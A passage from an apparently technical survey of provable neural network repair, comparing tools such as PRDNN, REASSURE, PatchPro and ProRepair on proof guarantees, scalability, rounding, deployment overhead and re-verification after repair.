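| APRNN | listed inputs, or regions with a list of corners | one layer and later biases in each program | changes in parameters and in outputs at the repair points | no repair with the chosen layer and on/off pattern |
| PREPARED | regions | one layer and later biases | weight change | nothing |
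| ProRepair | listed inputs, or boxes | the layers before the classifier | nothing | nothing |
| PRDNN | listed inputs, or regions of one or two dimensions | one value layer | weight change | no repair of that layer with the original on/off patterns |
| REASSURE | the linear regions around the faulty inputs | adds a patch | largest output change in the region | that no single correction meets the region's requirements |
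| PatchPro | boxes | adds a patch | nothing | nothing |

Point repair is the simplest to prove, because anyone can run the repaired network on the listed inputs and check the outputs. Fine-tuning that corrects the output for every listed input therefore has the same guarantee as PRDNN. PRDNN and APRNN add the negative result in the table's last column.

The check needs so little computation that point repair works on large image classifiers. Ma and colleagues repaired 24 versions of ResNet18 and VGG, each on 50 images that contained a backdoor trigger. ProRepair took 1.2 to 2.3 seconds per network, while PRDNN took from 15 minutes to more than six hours and failed on three networks because it needed over 256 gigabytes of memory. APRNN's linear program had no solution for two of the 24.

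PREPARED's minimum is the smallest weight change only among the repairs that its bounds accept, and a smaller valid repair may exist.

REASSURE's locality theorem holds only when the slope γ is large enough. When Chi and colleagues ran REASSURE on 35 ACAS Xu networks, the repairs changed the advisory on 85% of test inputs on average. A badly chosen γ or an error in the setup could explain this.

Among methods that edit weights in place, Goldberger and colleagues' search can give the strongest evidence that no repair exists, because its verifier covers every on/off pattern of the neurons. When ProRepair fails to find a repair, one may still exist.

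### Corners, linear regions and exact search

A region can contain infinitely many inputs, so running the network on each one can't prove that a repair holds throughout the region. Proving this requires other methods, and the exact ones scale badly. Goldberger and colleagues' search ran for several days on one ACAS Xu network without finishing, and PRDNN's software lists linear regions only in one or two dimensions.

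APRNN lists corners instead, and a box in which all 784 pixels of a digit image vary has 2^784 of them, or about 10^236. Ma and colleagues tested the effect by repairing a small digit classifier so that one image kept its label when some of its pixels varied by up to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1. With fewer than ten varying pixels, APRNN lowered accuracy by at most 1.28 percentage points. With 16 pixels, two of its 20 repairs failed, the average time exceeded 12,000 seconds, and accuracy fell by as much as 20 points. ProRepair finished each repair in under a second.

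A linear program can avoid the corners. Suppose a correction has slopes c₁ to c_d, and

c₁x₁ + … + c_dx_d ≤ t

must hold for every x in the box where each xᵢ lies between 0 and 1. Checking the corners gives 2^d inequalities. But the sum is largest when xᵢ is 1 wherever cᵢ is positive and 0 elsewhere, so the requirement only limits the total of the positive slopes. One extra unknown λᵢ per dimension expresses this:

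λᵢ ≥ 0, λᵢ ≥ cᵢ, and λ₁ + … + λ_d ≤ t.

For 784 pixels, this takes 784 extra unknowns and 1,569 inequalities. The general technique, linear programming duality, works for any region defined by linear inequalities and adds one unknown per inequality. REASSURE can use it to find its corrections, although Chi and colleagues list REASSURE among the tools that must check every corner.

REASSURE is slow because it handles one linear region at a time. Each patch guarantees the right label for a single region. On the larger of Chi and colleagues' two fully connected digit classifiers, REASSURE took 1,808 seconds for 50 adversarial examples, 3,674 for 100 and 7,399 for 200, or about 37 seconds each. With 500 examples, it exceeded the 10,000-second limit or ran out of memory.

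Duality should also work for APRNN's conditions, because in each one the slopes with respect to the input are linear in the unknown weights. This would remove the need to list the box's corners, but the whole box would still have to lie in one linear region, and Ma and colleagues also blame that requirement for the failed repairs.

### Proofs from bounds

ProRepair, PREPARED and PatchPro prove a repair by bounding the network's output over the whole input set, so the set doesn't have to lie in a single linear region. The bounds can be too loose to prove a correct repair, but the method scales to larger networks. Ma and colleagues put the limit for complete verifiers based on constraint solvers at hundreds of neurons, and for verifiers based on bounds at around 100,000.

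How far this goes depends on how tight the bounds are. Ma and colleagues repaired a small convolutional classifier for CIFAR-10 photographs so that one image kept its correct label when some of its 3,072 values varied by up to 2/255, or two brightness levels. They made 50 attempts for each number of varying values and repeated the test with three ways of computing bounds. Interval bounds treat neurons as if they varied independently. The other two methods, CROWN-Forward and auto-LiRPA, track how each neuron depends on the input, and auto-LiRPA is the more precise. The table shows how many of the 50 repairs ended with a proof:

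| varying values | interval bounds | CROWN-Forward | auto-LiRPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49 | 50 | 50 |
| 60 | 39 | 48 | 49 |
| 100 | 11 | 48 | 48 |
| 140 | 1 | 40 | 41 |
| 160 | 0 | 34 | 41 |

Each repair with auto-LiRPA took about one or two seconds. The success rate is already falling by the largest of these boxes, in which only 5% of the image's values can vary.

Ma and colleagues also repaired a digit classifier with all 784 pixels varying, and succeeded 49 times out of 50. The radius was 0.001, and the 256 grey levels of an ordinary digit image are about 0.004 apart, so the box around an image contains no other image with ordinary grey levels. The method can therefore handle 784 dimensions, but a repair at this radius gives little protection against altered images.

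PatchPro's boxes are much wider. Chi and colleagues repaired three digit classifiers on 50 to 1,000 images at a time, with radii of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.3. Each run took 13 to 1,283 seconds and corrected every adversarial example, and a standard suite of attacks found no remaining error inside the boxes. Chi and colleagues call these repairs provable, but their success rates measure corrected examples and resisted attacks, not boxes with a completed proof, and PatchPro can return a network without one. In their abstract, they claim provable repair in every case on several high-dimensional datasets. These can't include CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, because PatchPro repaired the classifiers for those datasets using estimated feature ranges.

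A patch with an exact guard can handle wide boxes more easily, because looser bounds only mean that the patch has to add more to the right label's score. ProRepair has no guard, so the weights it changes also affect every other input. PatchPro's proofs at 0.3 and ProRepair's at 2/255 therefore don't measure the same ability.

Chi and colleagues' comparison with ART shows how much the guard matters. ART also trains against verifier bounds, but it changes the network's own weights. On the digit classifiers, it corrected about 10% of the adversarial examples in most runs, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by more than 85 points, to about chance.

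Proofs are easier on ACAS Xu, where only five inputs vary. ProRepair split the input set into between 22 and 445 pieces to prove φ2 on its 36 networks. For APRNN, Ma and colleagues first had to divide the set into more than 500 pieces by hand. PatchPro's proofs for 35 networks took 18 to 30 seconds each, and its repairs changed none of the advisories in a separate test set. ART also proved φ2 on all 35, but changed 5.2% of those advisories on average.

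These proofs may not all concern the same requirement. In Ma and colleagues' version of φ2, the advisory "clear of conflict" must get the best score whenever the intruder is distant and much slower. The original φ2 of Katz and colleagues requires only that this advisory not get the worst score. Apart from ties, a network that meets Ma and colleagues' version also meets the original, but their version rules out every other advisory for those inputs.

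Besides the 423 competition problems, Tao and Thakur used PREPARED to make classifiers give the same label when an input changes slightly. These were image classifiers for CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet and a sentiment classifier built on the language model BERT. Even when a user edits only the last few layers, the proof needs bounds on the unedited layers' outputs, and loose bounds there can make a repair impossible to prove.

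The largest networks with provable edits are language models, but those proofs concern integrated gradients, which estimate how much each part of an input contributes to the output. Tao and Thakur constrained these gradients in the ProGrad experiments on Llama 3 and Qwen 3. Such a constraint does not prove that the output is correct, even for the listed inputs.

### How hard repair is in general

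Better algorithms may extend these limits, but repair also has a worst-case difficulty that no algorithm can avoid. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (25 September 2026) places region repair in Σ₂ᵖ, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, when at most k weights may change and their new values must come from a finite grid.

In the grid case, a proposed repair is a list of the changed weights and their new values. Checking it is ordinary verification, because all the weights are then constants. Verification is co-NP-complete, so a single counterexample shows that a proposed repair fails, but there may be no short proof that a correct one works.

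If the new weights can be any real numbers within linear limits, each neuron's total contains products of two unknowns. In the running example, the second neuron computes ax, where a is a weight to choose and x ranges over all inputs. The conditions are therefore polynomial instead of linear, and the problem falls in the class ∃∀ℝ, which contains questions of the form "are there real numbers such that, for all other real numbers, these polynomial conditions hold?"

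Both results are upper limits on the difficulty of repair. A lower limit comes from the case where k is zero. Nothing may change, so repair becomes verification, which makes repair at least as hard as any problem in co-NP. The paper's conjecture is that, in both cases, repair is as hard as any problem in its class.

If the conjecture for grid-valued weights is right, no tool that calls a verifier a polynomial number of times could settle every repair problem, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, which most researchers doubt. The paper proves the same limit for a related problem, detecting a hidden backdoor trigger whose values come from a finite set. Goldberger and colleagues' loop and ProRepair both alternate between repairing counterexamples and calling a verifier, so on some networks they would then need very many rounds or stop without an answer.

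A guarded patch avoids this search for weights, but it still requires finding every faulty region in the input set. That is at least as hard as verification, and there may be exponentially many faulty regions.

### Rounding the repaired weights

A deployed network stores its weights in a fixed format, often 32 bits or fewer, so rounding makes it differ from the network in the proof.

For a decoupled repair, it is easy to calculate how large a safety margin has to be. In the point repair of the running example, the output at 1.5 is

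−1 − 1.5Δa + 1.5Δw + Δb.

Rounding to two decimals moves each change by at most 0.005, so the output moves by at most 0.005 × (1.5 + 1.5 + 1) = 0.02 at 1.5 and by at most 0.0025 at 0.5. Tightening the linear program's limits from −0.2 to −0.18 at 1.5 and from −0.8 to −0.8025 at 0.5 gives Δa = 0.605 and Δw = 1.152. These round to 0.61 and 1.15, and the resulting outputs, −0.19 at 1.5 and −0.805 at 0.5, still meet the specification.

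An in-place edit of a hidden layer also needs a margin so that rounding doesn't switch neurons on or off. In the repair with a = 1.6, w = 2.2 and b = −1.1, the third neuron's total at 0.5 is exactly zero. If rounding raised b by 0.01, the neuron would switch on and N(0.5) would be −0.79, above the limit of −0.8. In a decoupled network, rounding the value weights can't switch any neuron.

Sometimes there is no room for a margin. In the decoupled region repair of the running example, a must be at least 0.8 to meet the requirement at one corner and at most 0.8 to meet it at another, so it must be exactly 0.8. Computers store weights in binary, where 0.8 has no finite form. The closest 32-bit number is about 0.80000001, which gives an output slightly below −0.8 at x = 1. The next 32-bit number down gives an output slightly above −0.4 at x = 0.5. With only a, w and b free to change, a repair exists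 in real numbers but not in any binary format. The violation is far too small to matter in practice, but a complete verifier that used exact arithmetic would report it as a counterexample.

For this reason, *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* treats rounding as a change of problem and recommends stating whether each tool searches over real or grid-valued weights. The paper shows that proving the specification for every set of weights within rounding distance is harder in general than verifying one fixed network, even when that distance is very small. Its argument relies on networks that use the same weight in several places, as convolutional layers do, and leaves open the case where each weight is used only once, as in ACAS Xu. It is usually better to round the weights first and then prove the specification for the stored network. ProRepair and PatchPro could do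 this by running their final bound computation on the rounded weights.

Even then, the proof usually assumes exact arithmetic, whereas a computer rounds after each multiplication and addition. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), whom the paper cites, found that verifying networks that run in fixed-width arithmetic is PSPACE-complete when the specification refers to individual bits. PSPACE contains the whole polynomial hierarchy, so in the worst case, verifying the network exactly as the computer runs it is at least as hard as grid-valued repair in exact arithmetic.

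## Network size, inference time and deployment

Editing weights in place doesn't increase a network's memory use or inference time, unless the network is compressed by leaving out zero weights and the repair makes some of them nonzero. Decoupled networks and patches add parameters and computation, in amounts that depend on which layer changed, how many regions were repaired and how the software stores the result.

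### Storing one changed layer

A decoupled network stored as two complete copies has twice as many parameters as the original. Tao and colleagues point out that only the original network and the one repaired value layer need to be stored.

This form also saves computation. Before the changed layer, both channels have the same weights and inputs, so those layers run only once. The changed layer applies different weights to the same inputs in each channel, so the channels' inputs differ from then on. Later layers therefore run twice, except the output layer, which runs only in the value channel because nothing uses the activation channel's output. The later layers' weights are the same in both channels, so they are stored only once.

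An ACAS Xu network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons and needs 13,000 multiplications per decision. The extra cost of a decoupled repair is:

| changed layer | extra parameters | extra multiplications |
|---|---|---|
| first hidden | 300 (2%) | 12,750 (98%) |
| second hidden | 2,550 (19%) | 12,500 (96%) |
| fourth hidden | 2,550 (19%) | 7,500 (58%) |
| sixth hidden | 2,550 (19%) | 2,500 (19%) |
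| output | 0 | 0 |

The repair that Sotoudeh and Thakur made to an ACAS Xu network changed only the output layer, so it need not have increased the network's size or inference time. Even two full copies of all 45 networks would take less than 6 megabytes, a tiny fraction of the size of the lookup table that the networks replaced.

Decoupling adds more storage when the repaired layer holds most of the network's weights. In the digit classifier that Fu and Li repaired, which has 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 256 neurons, the first hidden layer has 200,960 of the 269,322 parameters. A decoupled repair of that layer stores about 75% more parameters than the original network.

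### How large a patch is

REASSURE's guard turns every hidden neuron of the original network into an inequality with one weight per input. For a network with n inputs, h hidden neurons and k outputs, Tao and colleagues count the new parameters for each repaired region as

(n + 1)(h + k) + 1.

A patch has n weights and a bias for each of the h inequalities and each of the k parts of the correction, plus one parameter for the bound K. The smallest digit classifier has 89,610 parameters, and one patch for it adds 785 × 210 + 1 = 164,851 more.

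In HCAS, the collision-avoidance network with three inputs, the formula gives 521 parameters per region. But most of the 125 inequalities are redundant, and removing those leaves an average of 3.28 per region. The formula then gives about 34 parameters, while Fu and Li count an average of 66 new parameters per region, compared with about 3,000 in the original network. Their construction passes each inequality through two ReLUs and each part of the correction through one ReLU per sign. Storing separate weights for each ReLU gives 2 × 4 × (3.28 + 5) = 66, which probably explains the difference.

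Each patch has 66 parameters, so patches add more parameters than a full second copy of the network once they cover about 45 regions. Repairing all 87 faulty regions takes about 5,700 new parameters. The smaller decoupled form adds 650 parameters for any hidden layer after the first, which is fewer than ten patches add, and 100 for the first, which is fewer than two patches add.

Patches for images are much larger because every inequality has a weight for each pixel. The digit classifier with two hidden layers of 256 neurons gives 512 inequalities on 784 inputs, or about 400,000 weights for one patch before removing any redundant ones. The table assumes each repair needs its own region. Except for HCAS and AlexNet, the patch sizes come from the formula without pruning, so they include each inequality's weights once.

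| network | own parameters | one patch | all patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCAS | about 3,000 | 66 | 5,700 (87 regions) |
| digits, 2 hidden layers, 256 wide | 269,322 | 409,771 | 41 million (100 regions) |
| digits, 9 layers, 100 wide | 150,210 | 635,851 | 318 million (500 regions) |
| AlexNet, patch on features | about 60 million | about 500,000 | 25 million (50 regions) |

### Removing redundant inequalities

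An inequality is redundant if the others imply it. A linear program can test this by maximising the inequality's left-hand side subject to the others. If the maximum does not exceed the right-hand side, the inequality can be removed.

In the running example, the region from 0 to 1 has three inequalities. The first neuron is off and the second is on, and each of these conditions means x ≥ 0. The third neuron is off, which means x ≤ 1. Either copy of x ≥ 0 is redundant given the other, but removing both would leave the region with no lower bound. The redundancy tests therefore have to run one after another, each on the inequalities that remain.

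A bounded region in three dimensions has at least four sides, so HCAS's average of 3.28 shows that the limits on the inputs form some of the sides. The guard doesn't have to check these limits, because every valid input satisfies them. Pruning may help much less on images, because with 784 pixels the 256 inequalities from the first hidden layer can all be independent, so none follows from the others.

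Fu and Li describe pruning as an offline step after the repair. Pruning leaves the patch unchanged inside the region but can widen the band in which the patch fades out. In the running example with γ = 10, the two copies of x ≥ 0 both reduce the support, which reaches zero at x = −0.05. With one copy pruned, the support reaches zero at x = −0.1. Any check that γ is safe for the neighbouring regions should therefore use the pruned patch.

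### Patches that read features

A patch can be much smaller if it takes a late layer's features as input, because its inequalities then need one weight per feature instead of one per pixel. Fu and Li add about 500,000 parameters to AlexNet with each patch, which they estimate is 0.1% of what a patch on the image would need. That implies about 500 million parameters for the image patch, eight times the size of AlexNet. Without pruning, the image patch would need about 98 billion weights, the product of 650,000 neurons and 150,528 input values.

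Each patch takes a layer of 512 features as input. The part of the network it corrects, which comes after that layer, has only 199,690 parameters, less than half as many as the patch.

A patch applied to features loses locality for images, since very different images can have similar features. The proof still holds for the listed images, because the patch corrects the output for exactly the features they produce.

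For large classifiers, PatchPro applies its guard to the image and its patch to the features, which preserves locality but not the proof. Each patch is a single linear layer, so in a standard ResNet18, which has 512 features before its output layer, a patch for ten labels has 5,130 parameters.

The guard must also store the image at the centre of each neighbourhood it recognises, which is 3,072 values for a CIFAR-10 photograph. The deployed system therefore contains the images used for repair, which could matter if they are private.

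### Time per decision

Tao and colleagues found that patching 500 regions of the nine-layer digit classifier with REASSURE enlarged the network from 150,210 parameters to 318,075,710. Classifying one image then took a minute and 8 gigabytes of memory on a workstation graphics processor.

The number of weights alone doesn't explain the delay. They fill about 1.3 gigabytes at 32 bits each, and a processor of that class can do 318 million multiplications in well under a second. Some of the delay may come from how the software combines the patches. For each region, the stitched formula needs the largest support among that region and all later ones. With 500 regions, recomputing these supports every time would take 125,250 evaluations, while working backwards from the last region and keeping a running maximum takes 500. Even then, the patched network does about 2,100 times as many multiplications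 as the original.

Most of that work repeats what the original network has already done. To produce an output, the network determines which of its 800 hidden neurons are on, and this pattern identifies the linear region. A guard could compare the pattern with a stored one, which takes 100 bytes per region instead of 628,000 parameters. But the output would jump at the region's edge, because the patch would switch on and off without a band in which it fades.

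A lookup table for single images takes almost no time to run, but a table for whole regions is slower. Tao and colleagues built one that overrides the network's answer for every blend of a few given images. To check whether a new image is such a blend, it solves a small linear program for non-negative shares of the given images that add up to 1 and reproduce every pixel. Tao and colleagues describe the effect on inference time as significant.

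Chi and colleagues measure PatchPro's repair time but not the repaired network's inference time. For ACAS Xu, each patch is as large as the original network, so adding one doubles the number of parameters. The patch runs only on inputs covered by φ2, where it roughly doubles inference time. An aircraft computer has to meet its deadline on every decision, so its designers would have to plan for the doubled time.

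For an image outside every repaired neighbourhood, PatchPro's heuristic can add many patches. With 1,000 patches spread evenly over ten labels, it adds 100. But a sum of linear layers is a single linear layer, so the software could add up each label's patches in advance and store ten combined layers. It would then run one extra layer per image, however many repairs there were. The guard would still have to compare the image with up to 1,000 stored images.

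### Libraries and fixed hardware

Decoupled networks and patches need new inference code, and on an aircraft that code would have to go through certification.

REASSURE's patch uses only weighted sums and ReLUs, which every neural network library supports. But a chip that can only run layers in sequence can't run it directly, because the patch reads the network's input and adds its result at the end. An engineer would have to widen the existing layers to carry the patch alongside the network, and sometimes add layers. One patch needs three ReLU layers in a row, for the inequalities, the support and the correction, and the digit classifier that Fu and Li repaired has only two hidden layers. With 87 regions, finding the largest supports takes at least seven more layers, since each layer of pairwise comparisons can at best halve the number of candidates.

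Low precision can also switch a patch off where it should act. Deep inside the region, the guard computes

max(0, γz + 1) − max(0, γz),

which should be exactly 1. In 16-bit floating point, however, adding 1 to a number above 2,048 can leave it unchanged, and the difference is then 0. With γ = 10, this can happen once z exceeds about 205. In 32-bit arithmetic the limit is about 16.8 million. An equivalent formula for the support avoids the problem:

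s = max(0, 1 − max(0, −γz₁) − … − max(0, −γzₘ)).

Inside the region, every inner term is zero, so s is exactly 1. Outside, s falls by the same amounts as before and reaches zero at the same inputs. This version needs one ReLU per inequality instead of two.

A decoupled network needs an operation that ordinary networks don't have: each value neuron outputs either its weighted sum or zero, depending on the corresponding neuron in the other channel. General-purpose libraries can do this with a comparison and a multiplication. A chip that only offers weighted sums followed by ReLUs can't, and if the repaired function has jumps, no rewriting of the network for that chip can reproduce it exactly. A network repaired only in its output layer runs on such a chip unchanged.

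PatchPro's guard requires comparisons and a decision about which patch to run, so an ordinary processor would have to work next to the chip.

### Repairs that accumulate

A deployed network may need repair many times. In-place edits don't change its size, but each new linear program has to include the earlier repairs as constraints, or it may undo them. As these constraints accumulate, repairs take longer to compute, while inference time stays the same.

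Tao and colleagues note that a decoupled network's overhead doesn't depend on the specification, so repeated repairs of one value layer still store only one extra layer, and repairs spread over every layer store at most a second copy of the network. The linear program for each new repair again has to include the earlier ones.

Patching makes the network larger with every new region, but Fu and Li prove that a patch for a new region leaves earlier repairs correct if γ is large enough, so the old corrections don't have to be recomputed. The new patch can simply be added if its region touches none of the old ones. Otherwise the patches must be stitched together, and in Fu and Li's formula a region added at the end of the list enters the support of every earlier patch. Treating the patched network as a new original avoids the stitching, but the earlier patches' neurons then become extra inequalities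 in the next guard.

Sharing one patch among many repairs would stop the growth. Chi and colleagues tried this on their two CIFAR-10 classifiers, and a single patch corrected only 8% to 18% of the adversarial examples, while separate patches corrected all of them. Giving each neighbourhood a larger patch, with three hidden layers of 200 neurons, did not help. They suggest that the verifier's bounds become looser with every hidden layer.

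Moving the patches to feature space slows the growth but doesn't stop it. On AlexNet, 120 such patches would have as many parameters as the network itself.

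## Verifying the network again after repair

A repair proof covers only the specification the repair was for. Engineers who proved other properties before the repair need to know whether those still hold, and proving them again can take days, as it did for ACAS Xu.

An in-place edit can change the output on every input, so earlier proofs generally don't carry over to the repaired network. If the engineer adds the previously proved properties to the repair problem, the solver preserves them. Otherwise a verifier has to check them again, although it can reuse some of its earlier work.

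### Reusing the search after an in-place edit

Most complete verifiers use branch and bound. The verifier computes a lower bound on how far the output stays inside the permitted set. If the bound is negative but the verifier has found no real counterexample, it picks an undecided neuron and splits the problem in two, with the neuron on in one subproblem and off in the other. Each subproblem has a tighter bound. The splits form a tree, and the proof is complete when no leaf has a negative bound.

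Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, keep this tree and start the next verification from its leaves. Their tool, IVAN, requires both networks to have the same architecture, because each split refers to a particular neuron. Every split covers both the on case and the off case, so the leaves cover all the inputs whatever the new weights are. If the bound fails at a leaf, IVAN splits it further.

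In IVAN's worked example, verifying a network with four ReLUs from scratch takes nine bound computations. Verifying the edited network takes five if the search starts from the leaves of the old search tree. IVAN also removes splits that hardly improved the bound the first time, which reduces the count to three.

They tested IVAN on networks whose weights they had rounded to 16 or 8 bits, and on networks whose weights they had changed at random by 2%, 5% or 10%. The table gives the speed-up over verifying from scratch, so a value below 1 means that IVAN was slower:

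| network | 16-bit | 8-bit | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| digits, fully connected | 4.43 | 2.02 | 1.65 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| digits, convolutional | 3.09 | 1.71 | 1.97 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| photographs, convolutional | 2.52 | 1.78 | 1.29 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| photographs, wider | 1.87 | 1.53 | 1.42 | 1.08 | 0.96 |
| photographs, deeper | 3.21 | 1.25 | 1.32 | 1.06 | 1.05 |

On ACAS Xu, IVAN sped up verification 9.5 times for 16-bit weights and 3.1 times for 8-bit weights. The largest gain on a single property was 43-fold, from 75.5 seconds to 1.7, after IVAN cut a tree of 345 nodes to 28.

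Ugare and colleagues list repair as a use for IVAN but did not test it on repaired networks. Some repairs are tiny, such as the changes of a few thousandths that Goldberger and colleagues made to an ACAS Xu network. Others are much larger than 10%, and the last column suggests that the old tree would not help with these. The tree is also least useful for the property that prompted the repair, because the verifier stopped searching when it found a counterexample.

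For edits to the last layer, Ugare and colleagues prove how large a change can be while the old tree still works. With a single output, the limit is the proof's margin divided by the largest length of the vector that enters the last layer. Suppose the proved property is that the running example's output never falls below −1.2 for x from 0 to 2. The true minimum is −1, so the margin is 0.2. The vector entering the last layer is longest at x = 2, where the second and third neurons output 2 and 1 and its length is √5, or about 2.24. The old tree therefore still proves the property after any change to the output weights whose length is at most 0.2/2.24 ≈ 0.089.

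The smallest point repair that changes only those two output weights moves them by 0.6 and 3.4. This change has a length of 3.45, nearly forty times the limit, and it breaks the property because the output at x = 1 becomes −1.6.

### Proof transfer and other reuse

A verifier can also reuse part of a proof instead of the search. Incomplete verifiers pass a set of inputs through the network and compute, at each layer, a convex shape that contains every value the layer can produce. *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (2021) introduced proof templates, which are shapes at an intermediate layer from which the verifier has already proved the property. If the shape for a new input set fits inside a template, the verifier can skip the remaining layers. In the paper's experiments, up to 95% of the new proofs matched a template.

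Proof transfer, a 2022 method, applies templates across networks. According to Ugare and colleagues, it adapts the templates to the changed network, but it works only with incomplete verifiers and certain kinds of input change, such as altering a small patch of an image.

Templates should suit repairs that change only the early layers, because a template at layer k depends only on the layers after k. ProRepair's proxy boxes are templates, so they stay valid after any later repair of the feature extractor. An edit to the last layer invalidates every template, but the shapes for all the earlier layers remain correct, so the verifier only has to redo the final step.

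Templates don't always save time. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026) finds that their usefulness varies widely with the setting. A template has to be large enough for other shapes to fit inside it but small enough for the verifier to prove the property. Meeting both conditions becomes very unlikely when many neurons can be either on or off.

Two recent papers extend the reuse of search trees. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes a successor to IVAN that also estimates how much further each node needs expanding. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) applies IVAN's reuse of search trees to a series of queries about a single network.

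Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, describe a verifier that records each combination of on/off states it proves can't lead to a violation, then skips that combination in later queries. This made verification up to 1.9 times faster. Their soundness proof covers only later queries that concern the same network and are at least as strict, for example because the input set is smaller. ProRepair produces such queries when it cuts a region in half, so the records could help within one round of checking. After a weight edit the verifier has to discard them, because the same on/off states may now allow a violation.

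### Encoding a decoupled network for a verifier

A decoupled repair can also change the output on every input, so earlier proofs no longer apply. A standard ReLU verifier can't process the repaired network unless the repair changed only the output layer. No verifier for decoupled networks appears to have been published, but the standard encoding of a ReLU network can be adapted for them.

*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes an encoding as a mixed-integer program with a variable δ for each neuron, which is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off.

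In a decoupled network, the activation neuron and its partner in the value channel can share one δ. The activation neuron keeps its usual constraints. Suppose the value neuron's total z lies between l and u. Its output v must then satisfy

lδ ≤ v ≤ uδ and z − u(1 − δ) ≤ v ≤ z − l(1 − δ).

If δ is 1, the second pair of constraints forces v to equal z, even when z is negative. If δ is 0, the first pair forces v to be zero. These are the outputs that Sotoudeh and Thakur define for ReLU.

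The encoding needs no more on/off variables than the original network, so an ACAS Xu network still has 300. However, it differs slightly from the repaired network at the jumps, because both values of δ satisfy the constraints when the activation neuron's total is exactly zero. In the decoupled point repair of the running example, this happens at x = 1, where the network outputs −1.6 but the encoding also allows −0.467. A proof is still valid because the verifier has checked both values. But if the input set ends at x = 1, the verifier may report a violation there that doesn't occur in the network.

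Bounds would also be looser. If the verifier bounds a value neuron separately from its partner, it must allow v to be either 0 or z. The smallest convex shape containing both options has at least four times the area of the triangle that verifiers use for an ordinary ReLU with the same l and u. The verifier would probably have to split more neurons to compensate.

Reusing the old search tree partly makes up for this. A decoupled repair leaves the activation channel alone, so each split divides the inputs exactly as it did before. Where a leaf fixes the state of every neuron, the value channel is affine, and a single linear program can check whether the property still holds there. An in-place edit of a hidden layer moves the boundaries between the leaves, so this shortcut no longer works.

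### Which proofs survive a patch

If a patch outputs zero on every input a property covers, the old proof of that property still holds. REASSURE's patch is zero wherever the violations of the guard's inequalities, measured in units of 1/γ, add up to at least 1. A linear program can find the smallest total over the property's input set, and if that is at least 1, no further verification is needed. In the running example with γ = 10, take a property for x from −1 to −0.2. The nearest input, −0.2, violates x ≥ 0 by two units, so the patch is zero on the whole interval. The check takes one small linear program for each patch and property.

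If the sets overlap, only the patched region and the band around it need checking again. The band needs checking because nobody has derived a safe value for γ.

The patched network is still a ReLU network, but some verifiers don't support its architecture. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) patched a cruise controller with REASSURE and could not certify the result with the verifier NCubeV for this reason.

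A verifier that can process the repaired network may still compute loose bounds for the steep guard. Suppose one inequality's value z varies between −1 and 1 and γ is 10. The guard subtracts max(0, 10z) from max(0, 10z + 1), and the result lies between 0 and 1. Interval bounds treat the two terms as independent, so they give a range of −10 to 11. With 300 inequalities, the upper bound on the support is 300 × 11 − 299 = 3,001 instead of 1. If the correction is never larger than 1 and K is 1, the verifier can then only establish that the patch adds at most 3,001 to the output.

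The equivalent formula for the support, which subtracts the violations from 1, avoids this because its upper bound is 1 for any γ. Verifiers that track how neurons depend on one another should also do better than interval bounds. I found no published measurements of how γ affects verification time or the tightness of bounds, so these figures only show how bad the simplest method can be.

PatchPro's external guard is easier to reason about. Without the heuristic for inputs outside the boxes, a verifier has to check the patched network against an old property only where the property's input set overlaps a box. Each overlap is a box if the input set is one.

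### When the verify-and-repair loop ends

Many region repairs alternate between a verifier and a repair step, and this loop may never finish. Suppose a repair can change only one number, b, which starts at 0 and must be at least x for every x from 0 to 1. Each repair raises b just enough to correct the known counterexamples. If the verifier always returns the x halfway between b and 1, the counterexamples are 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on, and b never reaches 1. If the verifier returns the worst violation, x = 1, a single repair is enough.

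Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, analyse the loop of repair and verification as a way to solve optimisation problems that have a constraint for every input in a set. They prove that the loop ends for some simpler kinds of model but need not end in a general setting. They leave the question open for neural networks, though their experiments suggest that common verifiers work well in practice.

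The verify-and-repair loop ends for a decoupled network if each round repairs the whole linear region that contains the counterexample. There are finitely many regions, and the repairs never move them. Once the linear program includes a region's corners, no later counterexample can lie in that region, so the loop ends with either a repair or a proof that no repair of that layer exists. The same argument applies to REASSURE if γ is large enough that no patch creates a fault in a neighbouring region. In-place edits move the regions, so a corrected region may not exist in the next round.

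Restricting the new weights to a finite grid also guarantees that the loop of repair and verification ends, as long as every repair corrects all the known counterexamples. Each network that fails verification adds a counterexample that later repairs must correct, so the same network can't come up again, and the grid allows only finitely many networks. But there could be far too many rounds to run.

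### ReachECO: repairing a controller by reachability

ReachECO, a method by Kresse and colleagues, uses such a finite search to repair controllers. A controller reads the state of a system, such as a car's distance and speed, and chooses an action at regular intervals. The mistake that causes a crash may come many steps earlier. If a car is already going too fast to stop, correcting the last action doesn't help, so the method has to find the earlier action that made the crash unavoidable.

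Kresse and colleagues work with differentiable weightless controllers, which can be trained by gradient descent and converted exactly into circuits of small lookup tables. The controller first sorts each input into one of a fixed number of intervals, which divides the state space into finitely many boxes called policy cells. It takes the same action throughout a cell, so a verifier doesn't need to bound any neurons.

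ReachECO works as follows.

1. Starting from boxes that cover the initial states, it computes boxes that contain every state the system could reach at the next step, and splits them along the borders of the policy cells. It also checks the states the system passes through between steps.
2. If a box can lead to an unsafe state, ReachECO searches for other actions that keep the system safe from there. When it finds none, it goes back one step and looks for actions that keep the system safe for one step more.
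3. Each successful search gives a constraint listing the safe actions. A solver then chooses one action for each cell so that all the constraints hold, preferring actions close to the original ones. If the constraints conflict, ReachECO backs up further.
4. Checking resumes from the earliest step that the new actions affect. Earlier steps keep their proofs, because the controller behaves as before in every other cell.
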